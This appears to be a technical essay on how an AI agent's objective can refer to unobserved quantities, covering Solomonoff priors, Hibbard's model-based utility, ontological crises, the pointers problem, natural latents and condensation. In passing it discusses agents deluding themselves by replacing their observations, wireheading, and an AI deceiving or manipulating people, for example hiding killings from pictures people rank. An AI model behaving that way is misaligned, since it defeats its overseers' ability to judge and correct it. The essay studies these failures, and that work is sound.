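Suppose an objective rewards logs in the first half of the list. If the list is in alphabetical order, with tails as 0 and heads as 1, the first half consists almost exactly of the logs that begin with six tails, or of those that end with six tails if the list compares logs from the last toss backward. Another order could put every log with a head at toss 317 first, so that a log's position would show who won the bet. All these orders give the same set A and the same code lengths, so compression provides no reason to choose one over another. A designer who chooses the last order is adding a connection between position and the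 bet that compression doesn't supply.

The same problem affects probability distributions, where the noise part can be the random bits that a program turns into data. Inverting all those bits before the program uses them leaves the distribution of its outputs unchanged. *A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability* (2015) proves a more general result about any computable source of randomness that gives no single infinite sequence a positive probability, such as a biased coin. For every hypothesis in Solomonoff's mixture, some machine turns the source's output into data with the probabilities that the hypothesis assigns. The predictions therefore don't determine even the statistics of the random bits used to generate the data.

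### Two models of the same visible tosses

The third bet concerns tosses that aren't in any log. Two programs predict what the camera will record. The bias model stores 11% and applies it to each visible toss. The room model simulates the coin, the table, the screen and the camera, generates all 2,000 tosses at random, and outputs only the ones in view.

Let v be the visible results and w the hidden ones. The room model's probability for v is

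P_room(v) = the sum over w of P(v) · P(w) = P(v) = P_bias(v)

because the probabilities of all possible hidden results add up to one. If the visible tosses show the usual share of heads, both models need about 500 bits for the first series and about 250 for the visible half of the second. No log could ever favor one model over the other.

Code length does favor the bias model. If the room takes 300 more bits to describe than the bias, the room model's two-part code is 300 bits longer. The universal prior gives the room program 2^300 times less weight than the bias program, and this ratio never changes because both programs always predict equally well.

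The difference matters if the agent can affect the hidden tosses. Suppose a button swaps the coin for one that lands heads 90% of the time, and the agent has seen this happen on camera. It can now press the button for the hidden tosses only, and the original coin returns for the visible ones. In a room model that includes the button, pressing it raises the expected number of hidden heads from 55 to 450. A bias model may include the button's effect on visible tosses, but it contains no hidden tosses, so pressing the button for those tosses changes nothing in the model.

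The bias model is shorter here mainly because the camera records so little. If the agent also had video of the room and the sound of coins landing behind the screen, it would need a model of the room to predict them. A program that already simulates the room might need extra instructions to leave out the hidden tosses, so the program that includes them could be shorter. But a limited computing budget favors leaving them out, because simulating them exactly takes time and may not improve any prediction. So whether the model contains the hidden tosses depends on the data and the budget, not on whether anyone has bet on them.

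### Equivalent priors with different contents

Solomonoff's approach still leaves a choice between these models, even though it keeps every hypothesis. The universal prior has two equivalent forms, and an objective can refer to different things in each.

One form feeds random bits to a universal machine. The prior M(x) is the probability that the output begins with x. The other form mixes probabilistic hypotheses:

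ξ(x) = the sum over i of w_i · ν_i(x)

Here the ν_i are all the hypotheses whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, and the w_i are positive weights. Researchers already knew that the two forms agree up to a constant factor. Wood and colleagues prove that the two forms define exactly the same set of priors, apart from the value for the empty string.

For one direction of the proof, they split each program for the universal machine into a header that names a machine T_i and an input for that machine. If the header has length ℓ_i, then

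M(x) = the sum over i of 2^(−ℓ_i) · λ_i(x)

where λ_i(x) is the probability that T_i produces an output beginning with x when it runs on random bits. Every hypothesis ν is the λ_i of some machine, so M is a mixture of all of them. For the other direction, they start with a mixture and write each weight as a sum of powers of 1/2. For each term 2^(−k) in the weight of ν_i, they create a header of length k that starts a machine producing ν_i. The universal machine with these headers has exactly the mixture as its prior.

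*A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* describes the mixture as a two-stage process that first draws probabilistic laws of physics and then draws a history from them.

Going from T_i to λ_i discards everything a machine does except its output. The bias program and the room program have the same λ, so a mixture that lists each distribution once treats them as a single hypothesis, which assigns probabilities to logs and has no internal states. A prior that is a mixture of programs keeps the two separate, and each run of the room program on particular random bits includes 500 hidden results. An agent makes the same predictions with either prior, but the bet on the hidden tosses has something to refer to only in the mixture of programs.

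### Whole simulated histories

Mennen (2012), in *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, wanted an agent that could pursue things it can't observe. The proposal, which also appears in *Response to: Universal agents and utility functions*, starts from the premise that the world's program and the agent's actions determine everything that happens. The utility function U therefore takes a program q and a sequence of actions y as input. In AIXI's formula, the sum of rewards moves inside the sum over programs, where U can replace it. Up to a constant factor, the value of a plan y is

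the sum over q of 2^(−ℓ(q)) · U(q, y)

for all programs q that fit the observations so far. If each program includes its random bits, U can depend on any event in the simulation, including a hidden toss.

The main difficulty is writing U, which must identify the coin in the internal states of every program that fits the data. One program may simulate atoms, another fields, and a third something U's designer has never thought of. *Ontology identification* makes this point with an agent whose only goal is to maximize the amount of diamond. Even with unlimited computing power, the agent needs a rule for recognizing diamond in hypotheses nobody has inspected. *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions* notes that even the right domain is not obvious for a utility function that must apply to any possible universe. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* rejects the underlying assumption that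 utility is a function of complete worlds.

Another weakness is that data can't correct the agent's beliefs about permanently hidden events. One room program might give hidden tosses the usual 11% chance of heads, while another makes every hidden toss land heads but produces the same visible output. If the exception takes ten extra bits to state, the second program has about a thousandth of the first one's weight, however long the agent watches. The agent's estimate for the hidden tosses is reasonable only because a uniform law is shorter than one with an exception, and a different programming language could change the programs' relative weights.

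### Latent variables

An objective on latent variables needs only some parts of the simulation. The model part contains the rules that connect these variables to the observations, while the variables' values for a particular dataset are usually in the noise part. In the room model, for example, the program specifies which random bits decide the result of a given hidden toss, so those bits have a fixed meaning as long as the agent keeps this program and not just the distribution it produces.

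Hibbard proposed an objective of this kind to prevent self-delusion. The agent first finds the single most probable model q, given its history h of actions and observations. It then computes

u(h) = the sum over z of P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z)

where z ranges over the possible histories of the model's internal states. The designer doesn't know in advance which variables the agent will learn, so the objective starts as a specification, such as a description of a person, that the agent must match to something in its model.

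Hibbard illustrates this with an environment that has three binary variables, s, r and v. At each step, r takes the previous value of s, and v takes the previous value of r. The new s is 1 if the previous r and v differed and 0 if they were equal, but with probability 1% this value is flipped. The agent normally observes s and v, but can replace both observations with values it chooses. It earns 1 whenever its guess matches "the environment variable that is not observed", which is r.

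The observations usually repeat in a cycle of seven steps. Two binary variables have only four combined states, so the agent needs a third variable to explain the cycle and will very probably learn one that corresponds to r. If it replaces its observations, it can no longer detect the random flips of s. There is an even chance of at least one flip within 69 steps, so its guesses about r get worse. An agent maximizing u therefore does not replace its observations.

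This works because r affects what the agent later sees. The hidden tosses have no such effect, and if the agent selects the most probable model of the coin data, it gets the bias model. The specification "the tosses behind the screen" then matches nothing in that model. Hibbard recognizes that a specification can fail to match, in which case the agent fails or keeps looking. Hibbard also notes that in a deterministic environment, an agent with an accurate model no longer needs observations, so it loses the incentive to keep them accurate.

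Some objectives defined on internal states reward delusion. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives an example where the state includes the delusion and the utility is the reward after the delusion has altered it. The agent gets the highest utility in states where the delusion fixes that reward at 1. Hibbard replied, in a private communication reported in the paper, that model-based utility functions are different in spirit. The counterexample shows that a designer who moves the objective from observations to states must also choose the right states.

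### When the agent changes its model

The matched variables can disappear when the agent learns a better model. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of states and objects in a model. For example, a designer might use the motion of atoms to define the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature. If the agent switches to a quantum model in which atoms are not fundamental objects, the goal may no longer have a definite meaning.

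De Blanc suggests translating states of the new model into states of the old one. If U assigns utilities to the old states and φ maps each new state to a probability distribution over old ones, the agent can value a new state by the average of U under φ. A computer searches for φ and a map in the other direction, choosing the pair that best lets each model reproduce the other's predictions about the effects of actions and about sensor readings.

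In de Blanc's test, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right end. It then learns there are five. The best translation in ten runs matched the old ends to the new ends and divided the new middle position about equally between the two old middle ones. Only the new right end received a utility of 1, as expected. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and impractical for large models.

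Translation can also fail without producing an error. Suppose the agent replaces the room model with the bias model because it is shorter. If the bias model has only one state, φ must map that state to a fixed distribution over room states. The bet on the hidden tosses then has the same value whatever the agent does. The objective is still well defined, but it no longer gives the agent a reason to press the button or to leave it alone.

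### The pointers problem

The people who place the bets also have models, and their bets refer to variables in those models. In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth (2020) argues that human values in general depend on latent variables in people's models of the world. For example, someone may want a friend who went missing ten years ago to have lived happily, even if they never find out, rather than just want to believe it. But the friend's happiness is a variable in that person's model, and such variables may not match anything in reality, as when someone cares about the happiness of ghosts.

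The pointers problem is to say what it means for something in the world, or in another agent's model, to correspond to these variables, and to find which things do, if any. Wentworth describes an AI that shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. People give low ranks to worlds with pictures of mass graves, but they don't notice killings that the pictures leave out. The AI may conclude that people want mass killings kept out of the news. Asking people to rank the AI's actions instead works only if they can predict the consequences. The AI inherits people's mistakes if it relies on their model, but its own model may lack the variables they care about.

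Observing people's choices doesn't settle the matter either, because choices don't show how much people value things they can't affect. For example, a bettor without access to the button can't make a choice about it that would show how much they value a hidden head.

A model doesn't have to compute every variable it contains. Wentworth's agents use lazy evaluation, which means they compute part of a model only when a decision requires it. This is how a person can value the happiness of strangers they will never think about. Similarly, a room model could keep the rule for the hidden tosses and apply it only when the agent considers pressing the button. This would add little computing time, but the model's description would still be longer than the bias model's.

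In *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021), Abram Demski distinguishes the mismatch between ontologies from related difficulties, such as people's limited ability to evaluate options and an AI's incentive to manipulate them. In Demski's example, people talk about depression as a single hidden condition, but many psychologists regard it as a group of phenomena that reinforce one another. An AI that models each of these phenomena separately has no variable for depression. It shouldn't respond by convincing people that depression has been cured, or by going back to their less accurate model.

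Wentworth suggests translating between the two models. Demski objects that no good translation may exist, and proposes judging the AI from the point of view of the person it is helping. The AI tracks depression if, according to that person's beliefs, its estimates correlate reliably with the true condition. The estimates are compared with the condition itself, not with the person's opinion of it, because an AI could match that opinion by deceiving the person. The person can also conclude that the AI's estimates are better than their own, as they might with an expert psychiatrist's.

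This test distinguishes the two coin models. A bettor who understands the button expects more hidden heads after the agent presses it. The room model's estimate of hidden heads also rises, but the bias model has no such estimate, so the bettor can reject the bias model without understanding how the room model works inside.

Sometimes even the person whose beliefs change doesn't know what should replace the old variable. Demski imagines a society that justifies honesty and family loyalty by saying they make ancestral ghosts happy. If its members learned that there are no ghosts, they could keep the rules without the justification, give up everything they had based on ghosts, or keep only the values they would have reached anyway. They may not be able to work out from their old beliefs which of these is right, and Demski says they would need philosophical help to decide.

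### Whether people are part of the model

This assumes that a good model contains people and objects. *Synthesizing Standalone World Models, Part 4* argues that it should, because universes with several levels of organization, such as molecules, cells and organisms, have shorter descriptions. The description can give the high-level history first and then add corrections for the details.

A commenter replied that simple laws of physics and the initial conditions already generate the entire history, so describing the higher levels saves nothing. The commenter later added that if the initial conditions are unstructured noise and the laws are very simple, the minimal sufficient statistic contains only the laws.

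The Game of Life illustrates this. Suppose we fill a 1,000 by 1,000 board by tossing a fair coin for each cell, then record the next 400 steps. Let A be the set of all histories that the rules can produce from boards of this size. A takes few bits to describe and has 2^1,000,000 members. The recorded history has a complexity of about a million bits, because it includes the random first board. A is therefore a sufficient statistic, and it is already so simple that no other can be much simpler. The position of every glider is in the noise part. An objective that takes only A as input gives the same value to a history where the gliders survive and one where they are all destroyed. In a universe with simple laws, an objective of this kind would give the same value to every history those laws allow.

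The theory may not guarantee even a model that contains only the laws. If any finite set can be a model, using an early portion of the list of simple strings as the model can put the laws in the noise part too, as it did with the music.

The premise that the initial state is pure noise is restrictive if the laws are reversible, meaning that each state has exactly one possible predecessor. A later state then has about the same complexity as the initial one, up to the bits needed to describe the laws and the elapsed time. Suppose the initial state is n bits of pure noise, and only one in 2^k states has a certain kind of order. A state with that order can be described in about n − k bits, plus the description of the order. If the order is rare and easily described, no later state can be that compressible, so the order can't arise. People therefore probably need a more orderly initial state,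 but it may still be a random member of some simple set of orderly states. The minimal model then contains the laws and the description of that set, and the people are still in the noise part.

The post's author replied that structure in the distant future might help compress the initial conditions. Many details of the early universe had to be just right for a complex system to arise, so describing the system might take fewer bits than listing those details. The commenter found it odd that a simple future state could determine the whole past, since simple states usually arise when information is lost. The author answered that the laws of the Standard Model of particle physics are reversible. But reversibility also means that the future state is about as complex as the initial one, so describing the future can save bits only if the initial conditions weren't pure noise. The author had also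 conceded that one simple moment is enough for a short description, and that every other moment could be unstructured without making the description longer.

The commenter also suggested that constant random disturbances might favor high-level structure, because it is more robust to them. They would make low-level prediction harder, but the model part still wouldn't include people. A law with random events defines a probability distribution over histories, and if a history is typical of that distribution, the law is an adequate model and the random events are the noise.

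The author later argued that limited precision has a similar effect. If we describe the initial state with finitely many digits, the digits we leave out influence later events, so even a deterministic law looks random. This explains where the randomness could come from, but the same two-part code still applies. The commenter pointed out that the missing digits must then not follow a simple pattern, which is testable. If they did, a Solomonoff predictor could recover them from coarse observations, and the high-level description would probably not be the shortest.

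Limits on computation are more promising. The commenter mentioned that a version of Kolmogorov complexity with bounded memory might favor descriptions with several levels. An observer who can't simulate every cell may need rules for gliders to predict the board at all, so those rules belong in the model part. The noise part still specifies which gliders are on this particular board, just as it specifies the individual people in a universe. But the model now has variables for the positions of gliders, and an objective can use them to refer to a particular glider.

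## Finding the same quantity in two different models

If an agent's objective refers to gliders, and the agent switches from a model with variables for gliders to one that simulates every cell, it needs a way to find the gliders in the new model. The structure function, as Vereshchagin and Vitányi define it, doesn't help with this. It ranks whole models by two numbers, the complexity of a set and the number of its members, and neither depends on the parts of the program that prints the set.

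Given a long video of a dog, one program might produce a set of similar videos by simulating atoms, and another by moving dog-shaped patches of color around a screen. In the first program, the dog is a stable cloud of atoms. A designer who wants an agent to look after the dog has to find that cloud, and the two numbers don't distinguish it from any other cloud. A measure of similarity between videos wouldn't help either, because it compares only the programs' outputs.

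A defender of two-part codes could reply that they allow several models of the same data, including models with clearly labeled parts. For example, a model of some measurements might describe them as scattered around a few centers. If two such models both fit, we can compare their centers, but only because we chose a class of models that has centers. The atomic model of the video has no part labeled as the dog.

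Another idea is to allow only programs whose parts resemble simple patterns in the sensory data. Dog-shaped patches of pixels follow simple statistical rules, so some simple program describes them. If real dogs cause those patches, a program with a similar internal structure should describe the dogs, and the part in the corresponding place would represent the dog. This idea still lacks a definition of similarity between the internal structures of two programs.

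Two more developed theories, natural latents and condensation, identify a variable by how much it reveals about the data and how much the data reveal about it, rather than by inspecting programs.

### Natural latents

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to two observables, X₁ and X₂, but whose latent variables may be completely different. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is.

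The answer uses two quantities from information theory. H(Y|Z) is the average number of bits needed to specify Y to someone who already knows Z. I(Y;Z|W) is the average number of bits that Y reveals about Z to someone who already knows W. A latent variable Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: I(X₁;X₂|Λ) = 0. For someone who knows Λ, neither observable reveals anything more about the other.
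- Redundancy: H(Λ|X₁) = 0 and H(Λ|X₂) = 0. Each observable is enough to work out Λ by itself.

The temperature of a gas comes close to meeting both conditions if the observables are the exact states of two distant regions in the same container. Measuring either region gives a precise temperature, and once we know the temperature, the remaining details of one region reveal almost nothing about the other.

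Wentworth and Lorell assume that Bob's latent satisfies mediation, as it should if his model explains everything the observables have in common. They prove that if Alice's latent is natural, Bob's latent determines it. Redundancy lets us compute Alice's latent as either f₁(X₁) or f₂(X₂). Given the value of Bob's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. But f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are always equal, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it has a single possible value. Each value of Bob's latent therefore allows only one value of Alice's.

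They also prove the converse, that only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob can use X₁ as his latent, because someone who knows X₁ learns nothing more about X₂ by seeing X₁ again. He could also use X₂. If Alice's latent is a function of every latent Bob might choose, it must be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

In practice, the conditions hold only approximately. Suppose Bob's latent leaves the observables with at most ε_med bits in common, and either observable leaves at most ε_red bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent. Then

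H(Alice's latent | Bob's latent) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

If both agents have natural latents over the same observables, each latent determines the other, up to errors of this kind.

The theorem doesn't provide a way to find the function that translates between Alice's latent and Bob's, and the function may take too long to compute. For example, Bob might store a large latent scrambled by a one-way function. His version would still determine Alice's, but no fast program could compute hers from his. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents trying to communicate would still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents.

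Many pairs of observables have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if X₁ and X₂ are independent given some quantity that can be computed from each one alone. For example, if X₁ is a fair coin toss and X₂ is a copy of the result with a 10% chance of error, the two share about half a bit of information, but the only quantity that can be computed exactly from each one alone is a constant.

### The bias of the coin and toss 317

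In the coin log, let the observables be the first 500 tosses and the last 500. The tosses are independent given the bias, so the exact bias satisfies mediation. Each half lets us estimate the bias to within about 0.014. But no finite log determines every digit of the bias, so we must round it to satisfy redundancy even approximately.

Suppose all biases are equally likely initially, and Alice's latent records only which of ten equal intervals contains the bias, which takes about 3.3 bits. By a rough calculation, seeing either half of the log leaves about 0.4 bits of uncertainty about the interval on average, and the halves share another 0.6 bits of information that the interval doesn't capture. If Bob's latent is equally imperfect, the theorem guarantees only that it is missing at most about 1.5 of Alice's 3.3 bits. A longer log allows narrower intervals, which adds bits to the latent while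 the errors stay about the same size.

Wentworth and Lorell work through a coarser example. Carol tosses a coin 1,000 times, notes whether most tosses were heads, and then does the same with another 1,000 tosses. All biases are again equally likely in advance. The second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first, nearly all of it from coins close to fair. The theorem implies that someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority.

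Toss 317 fails the redundancy condition. Its result is recorded in the first half of the log, but the second half contains no information about it beyond the coin's bias. If the coin lands heads 11% of the time, the result has half a bit of entropy, and someone with only the second half lacks all of that information. Natural latents therefore exclude the same noise that a good short model of the log leaves out.

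The choice of observables also affects how well each one determines the bias. If we treat every toss as a separate observable, no single observable comes close to determining it. Wentworth and Lorell discuss the same issue for 1,000 rolls of a die and recommend grouping the rolls into two halves, because their error bound grows with the number of observables.

The theorem partly connects the room model to the bias model from the previous section. The room model's latents explain everything that the two halves of the log have in common, so they determine the rounded bias, up to the errors above. An objective that refers to the bias can therefore still refer to it after a switch to the room model. The theorem doesn't guarantee the same for an objective that refers to the hidden tosses after a switch from the room model to the bias model, because the visible tosses don't determine the hidden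 results.

### Natural latents for individual strings

The theorem also has a version for individual strings, which uses program length in place of entropy. Given strings x₁, …, x_k, a candidate latent string Λ satisfies mediation if Λ, together with a separate remainder for each string, is close to the shortest description of all the strings jointly. It satisfies redundancy if, for each string, Λ together with some remainder is close to the shortest description of that string alone.

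Either condition is easy to meet without the other. A complete description of all the strings satisfies mediation, and an empty string satisfies redundancy. But if Λ satisfies mediation to within ε bits and Λ′ satisfies redundancy to within ε′ bits, then

K(Λ′|Λ) ≤ O(ε + ε′ + log K(x₁, …, x_k))

A short program can therefore compute Λ′ from Λ. If both strings satisfy both conditions, a short program can also do the reverse.

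This version can recover the music that the minimal sufficient statistic missed. Suppose two old copies of the same performance each contain one million bits of music and three million bits of their own scratches. Together they have a complexity of about seven million bits, because we need to describe the music only once. The music therefore satisfies both conditions. An early portion of the list of simple strings, which was the best model of a single copy, doesn't contain what the two copies have in common.

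The same method could help two agents agree on a category from very few examples. For example, a customer in a foreign bar might point at an unfamiliar drink and ask for another. If the customer and the bartender both look for a string that several drinks have in common, and drinks of different kinds share nothing, they will sort the drinks the same way and find nearly equivalent strings for each kind. This assumes that they already agree on what counts as one drink and share the background knowledge that makes different kinds of drink independent.

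The theorem also doesn't show that natural latents exist. One suggested construction is to take a complex program Λ that halts on every input, run it on several long random strings, and use the outputs as the data. Λ should then be a natural latent of the outputs. This resembles Vitányi's definition of sophistication, except that several strings share one function.

The construction needs a further condition, because a program can be complex without leaving any trace in its outputs. For example, Λ might contain a random 1,000-bit key and flip the bits of a 1,000-bit input wherever the key has a one. The outputs are then as random as the inputs, and nobody could recover the key from them. Describing an output using Λ would waste about 1,000 bits, so Λ fails the redundancy condition. The construction works if Λ instead prints the key as a header and then copies its input, since every output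 contains the whole key. This second example proves that natural latents of any size exist, but not that they exist in recordings of the world.

### Condensation

A natural latent is a single variable shared by all the observables. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) also allows variables that only some of the observables share, and it keeps the information specific to each observable. It starts from a list of "given" variables, which we can think of as the answers to questions someone might ask.

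*Condensation* (Demski, 2025) explains its theory with an imagined information desk. Visitors ask one or more questions at a time. Each notebook behind the desk has tags showing which questions it helps to answer, and a clerk must fetch every notebook tagged with any of the visitor's questions. The goal is to minimize the total amount of text fetched, regardless of how much storage or thinking that takes.

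If fluid mechanics and population dynamics both use differential equations, it is best to put differential equations in a separate notebook tagged with both subjects. Repeating the material in the other two notebooks would give a visitor who asked about both subjects the same material twice, and combining everything in one notebook would give a visitor who asked about only one subject material they didn't need. Ordinary compression minimizes only the total length, so it allows the single notebook even if no part of it corresponds to a recognizable subject.

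In the probabilistic theory, the notebooks are latent variables, the tags specify each latent's scope, and the amount of text is entropy. When clerks fetch a notebook, they also fetch every notebook that has all its tags and more, so a narrow notebook doesn't need to repeat information in the wider ones. Eisenstat's "conditioned score" therefore counts only the bits that each latent adds to those with wider scopes. For any set of questions, the score is at least the entropy of the answers. If the two are equal for every set, Eisenstat calls the arrangement a perfect condensation.

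Kirchner (2026), in *elementary condensation*, gives a small example. A fair coin flip determines the topic, animals or tools. Then three words are chosen independently, each "cat" or "dog" if the topic is animals, or "hammer" or "saw" if it is tools. The table shows how many bits it takes to look up the words under three arrangements.

| Words requested | Entropy of the answer | Every word stored whole | Topic stored for all three words | Topic stored for words 2 and 3 only |
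|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one word | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Word 1 and one other | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Words 2 and 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| All three | 4 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Only the arrangement that stores the topic for all three words is perfect. Each of the others stores the topic more than once, so some visitors have to read it repeatedly.

Eisenstat's objectivity theorem shows that if two condensations of the same givens are both perfect, then for any latent in one, the latents in the other with the same or wider scope together determine it. Two people who organize the givens perfectly must therefore have corresponding concepts, although they may divide the information differently between latents of wider and narrower scope. When the scores are only close to perfect, the theorem bounds the number of missing bits, but more latents may be needed to achieve that bound because some information can end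 up in latents with neighboring scopes.

A condensation is perfect only if each answer determines every latent that contributes to it, as the word "dog" reveals that the topic is animals. A single toss doesn't reveal a coin's bias, so a good condensation of the coin log needs long batches of tosses as its givens.

Some sets of variables have no perfect condensation, however we group them. Suppose two of the given variables are fair coin tosses and the third records whether they match. Any two determine the third, so the three answers contain two bits in total. But no two of them share any information that a common notebook could hold, so each needs its own notebook, and a visitor who asks for all three has to read three bits.

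Any natural latent gives a condensation if we store it in a notebook tagged with every question and put the rest of each observable in a notebook of its own. A nearly perfect condensation also gives a weaker kind of natural latent if we choose some of its givens and combine the latents that contribute to more than one of them. We can recover this combined latent even if any one of the chosen givens is missing.

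Condensation and natural latents treat noise differently. In Demski's account of the coin example, the bias is the latent that contributes to everything, and the individual tosses have latents of their own. A condensation can keep toss 317, which natural latents exclude, so an objective can refer to it. But the theory doesn't show that toss 317 matters, because the toss gets its own latent only if someone includes it among the questions.

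### Condensation for programs

The version of condensation that uses programs works poorly for single tosses. Gillen's *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting* describes a main program that can read from a list of other strings. The score for a set of observations, where lower is better, is the total length of the strings the program needs to reproduce them. For a picture of two red squares on a black background, the list might contain one string for red squares in general, one for each particular square, and one for the background.

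Gillen's difficult case is a random string in which 70% of the bits are ones. Ideally, the main program would contain the 70% figure, and each bit would have its own short string. But a useful string must be at least one bit long, so the figure can't make these separate strings any shorter. The best program either omits the figure or stores the bits in groups, which makes a single bit harder to look up. Storing each toss in the coin log separately would take 1,000 bits, about twice the log's complexity.

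According to Gillen, Eisenstat has an unpublished remedy in which the main program assigns a probability p to each of the other strings, and each string counts as −log p instead of its length. The tosses in the coin log would then take about 500 bits in total, so the bias would be worth recording. Gillen finds this version cleaner in theory but harder to apply to examples.

Other researchers look for weaker conditions under which two people must still have related concepts. Suppose two people summarize the same random walk by noting its position at a few times, and they choose different times. Their notes don't match one to one. But a few positions in one person's notes are enough to estimate each position in the other's, so an objective that refers to one set of notes could still be translated approximately into the other.

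The theory has had little testing. Kirchner computed the score for features found in small language models, but did not check whether two representations with good scores agree with each other. Demski questions the theory's assumptions. The theory ignores how much computation is needed, and its results depend on visitors asking several separate questions at once. If we treated each visitor's questions as one complicated question, we could compress every possible answer separately and fetch only the one we needed, and the incentive to build shared concepts would disappear. Demski suggests that penalizing storage as well as retrieval might restore it.

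### Whether different objectives favor the same information

Natural latents and condensation don't take an agent's objective into account, but an agent with limited memory has a reason to keep whatever information its objective requires. *Natural Abstraction* studies whether agents with different utility functions prefer the same encoding, which is a rule for turning states into signals. In its simple model, an agent observes the state of its environment, stores one of a limited number of signals, and then chooses an action based on the signal alone. The agent's utility depends on the state and the action.

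A theorem by David Blackwell implies that one encoding is at least as good as another for every possible utility function exactly when someone could produce the second encoding's signals by processing the first's, perhaps with some randomness. If this is possible, an agent with the first encoding can do the processing itself and act as it would with the second. If it isn't, the second encoding allows some pattern of actions that the first doesn't, and we can construct a utility function that rewards this pattern.

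This leaves almost no room for agreement between models. Among deterministic encodings with the same number of signals, none is better than another for every utility function. For example, an agent that can store one bit about a series of coin tosses would store the result of toss 317 if it had bet on that toss, but would store whether the share of heads is above some threshold if it had bet on the coin's bias. Even for a single utility function, the best information to store may be unrelated at different memory sizes, so an agent that gains one more signal may do best to discard everything it used to record.

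Agents agree more if they care only about some system that the state reveals imperfectly. Two states that lead to the same beliefs about the system can then share a signal without loss to any of the agents. For agents who care only about the coin's bias, all logs of 1,000 tosses with the same number of heads can share a signal, so 1,001 signals are enough. With fewer signals, the agents again disagree about which numbers of heads to treat alike.

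Much stronger agreement is possible if all the agents live in the same world and care only about outcomes there. *Natural Abstraction* gives an example in which the state has two unrelated features, one with four values and the other with five. Each action targets an outcome and succeeds only if the agent correctly names the value of one feature. Actions that use the four-valued feature also fail at random 1% of the time.

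With four signals, an agent succeeds 99% of the time if it records the four-valued feature and 80% of the time if it records the five-valued one. With five signals, it can record the five-valued feature and always succeed. Agents with the same number of signals therefore prefer the same encoding, whichever outcome they want, but agents with four signals and agents with five record unrelated information.

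In another of these constructed worlds, all agents prefer the same encoding when there are four signals, disagree when there are five to thirteen, and agree again when there are fourteen. Agreement between two agents of similar ability therefore doesn't guarantee that a more capable agent will use the same concepts. The post treats these examples as demonstrations of what is possible and leaves open which conditions in realistic environments would lead to agreement.

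Asking instead what most agents prefer can still be ambiguous, because different majorities of utility functions may favor encoding A over B, B over C, and C over A. *Natural Abstraction* avoids such cycles by comparing encodings by their average utility or their chance of being the best.

Wentworth and Lorell expect many different systems to represent natural latents, because a natural latent is the smallest variable that explains everything the observables have in common. This is a good reason to keep one for a system that has to predict one part of the world from another with limited memory, but not for an agent whose objective depends on a detail the two parts don't share.

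### Quantities with one record or none

The converse part of Wentworth and Lorell's theorem shows that their assumptions can't guarantee a translation for a quantity with no redundant record. For example, the second half of the coin log is a permitted latent for the two halves, but it doesn't contain toss 317. Two agents can therefore agree on every prediction and explain everything the halves have in common, even if only one has a variable for that toss.

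Adding a second record can change this. Suppose a witness wrote every result on a scorecard, and we take the camera's log and the scorecard as the two observables. Either is enough to find toss 317. Any model that fully explains why the two records agree must then determine the result, even though the order of the tosses was noise when we compared the two halves of one log. A designer could therefore make a quantity easier to refer to by having two instruments record it.

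The hidden tosses have no record. Condensation partly gets around this, because Demski notes that the givens need not be observable and can include things people already believe in. Two agents could therefore put the hidden tosses on their list of questions. But the objectivity theorem applies only if the agents have the same givens, so they would first need to know which variables in their two models stand for the hidden tosses. The same obstacle arises in the pointers problem when someone cares about the happiness of a missing friend.

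A guarantee for the hidden tosses would require an assumption that rules out the bias model, and that assumption can't come from code length or the visible tosses.

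## Objectives that reward structure itself

If an objective refers to gliders or to a particular coin toss, its designer has to find those things again in every new model the agent adopts. Some researchers have proposed objectives that reward learning, compression or some other general kind of structure, without referring to any particular thing. Such an objective could apply in any world and under any model.

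### Surprise and the static screen

The simplest candidate is surprise. If the agent's model gave an observation probability p, the agent receives a reward of log 1/p bits, so it has a reason to go wherever its predictions fail. Suppose the agent is near a screen of static with 1,000 pixels, each black or white at random. Even the best model gives every frame a probability of 2^(−1,000), so the agent gets 1,000 bits per frame forever. The reward from anything it can learn to predict shrinks as it learns. The agent therefore stays in front of the screen, even though it learns nothing there.

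A reward for surprise doesn't distinguish uncertainty that learning can reduce from randomness that it can't. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) call this the "Noisy TV" problem in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*. In terms of a two-part code, the agent collects its reward from the noise part.

### Information about which hypothesis is true

*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau) proposes an agent with no external reward, whose only goal is to explore its world completely. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) compares three versions of this agent. Like AIXI, each predicts the next percept e with a mixture ξ of hypotheses ν, weighted by w(ν).

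A percept can be improbable under this mixture because the agent doesn't know which hypothesis ν is true, or because the true hypothesis is itself random. Two of the versions don't distinguish between these causes. The Shannon agent's utility for a history h is −log ξ(h), which is again surprise, and the Square agent's is −ξ(h). In a deterministic world, both agents still seek knowledge, because only ignorance can make a percept improbable there.

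The third version, from Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, values only what a percept reveals about the hypotheses:

u(e) = Ent(w before e) − Ent(w after e)

Ent(w) is the entropy of the weights, the sum of w(ν) · log 1/w(ν). Before the percept arrives, the expected value of u is the sum over ν of w(ν) · KL(ν ‖ ξ), which measures how much the hypotheses' predictions differ from the mixture's. The static is random under every reasonable hypothesis, so the expected value of u from watching it is zero.

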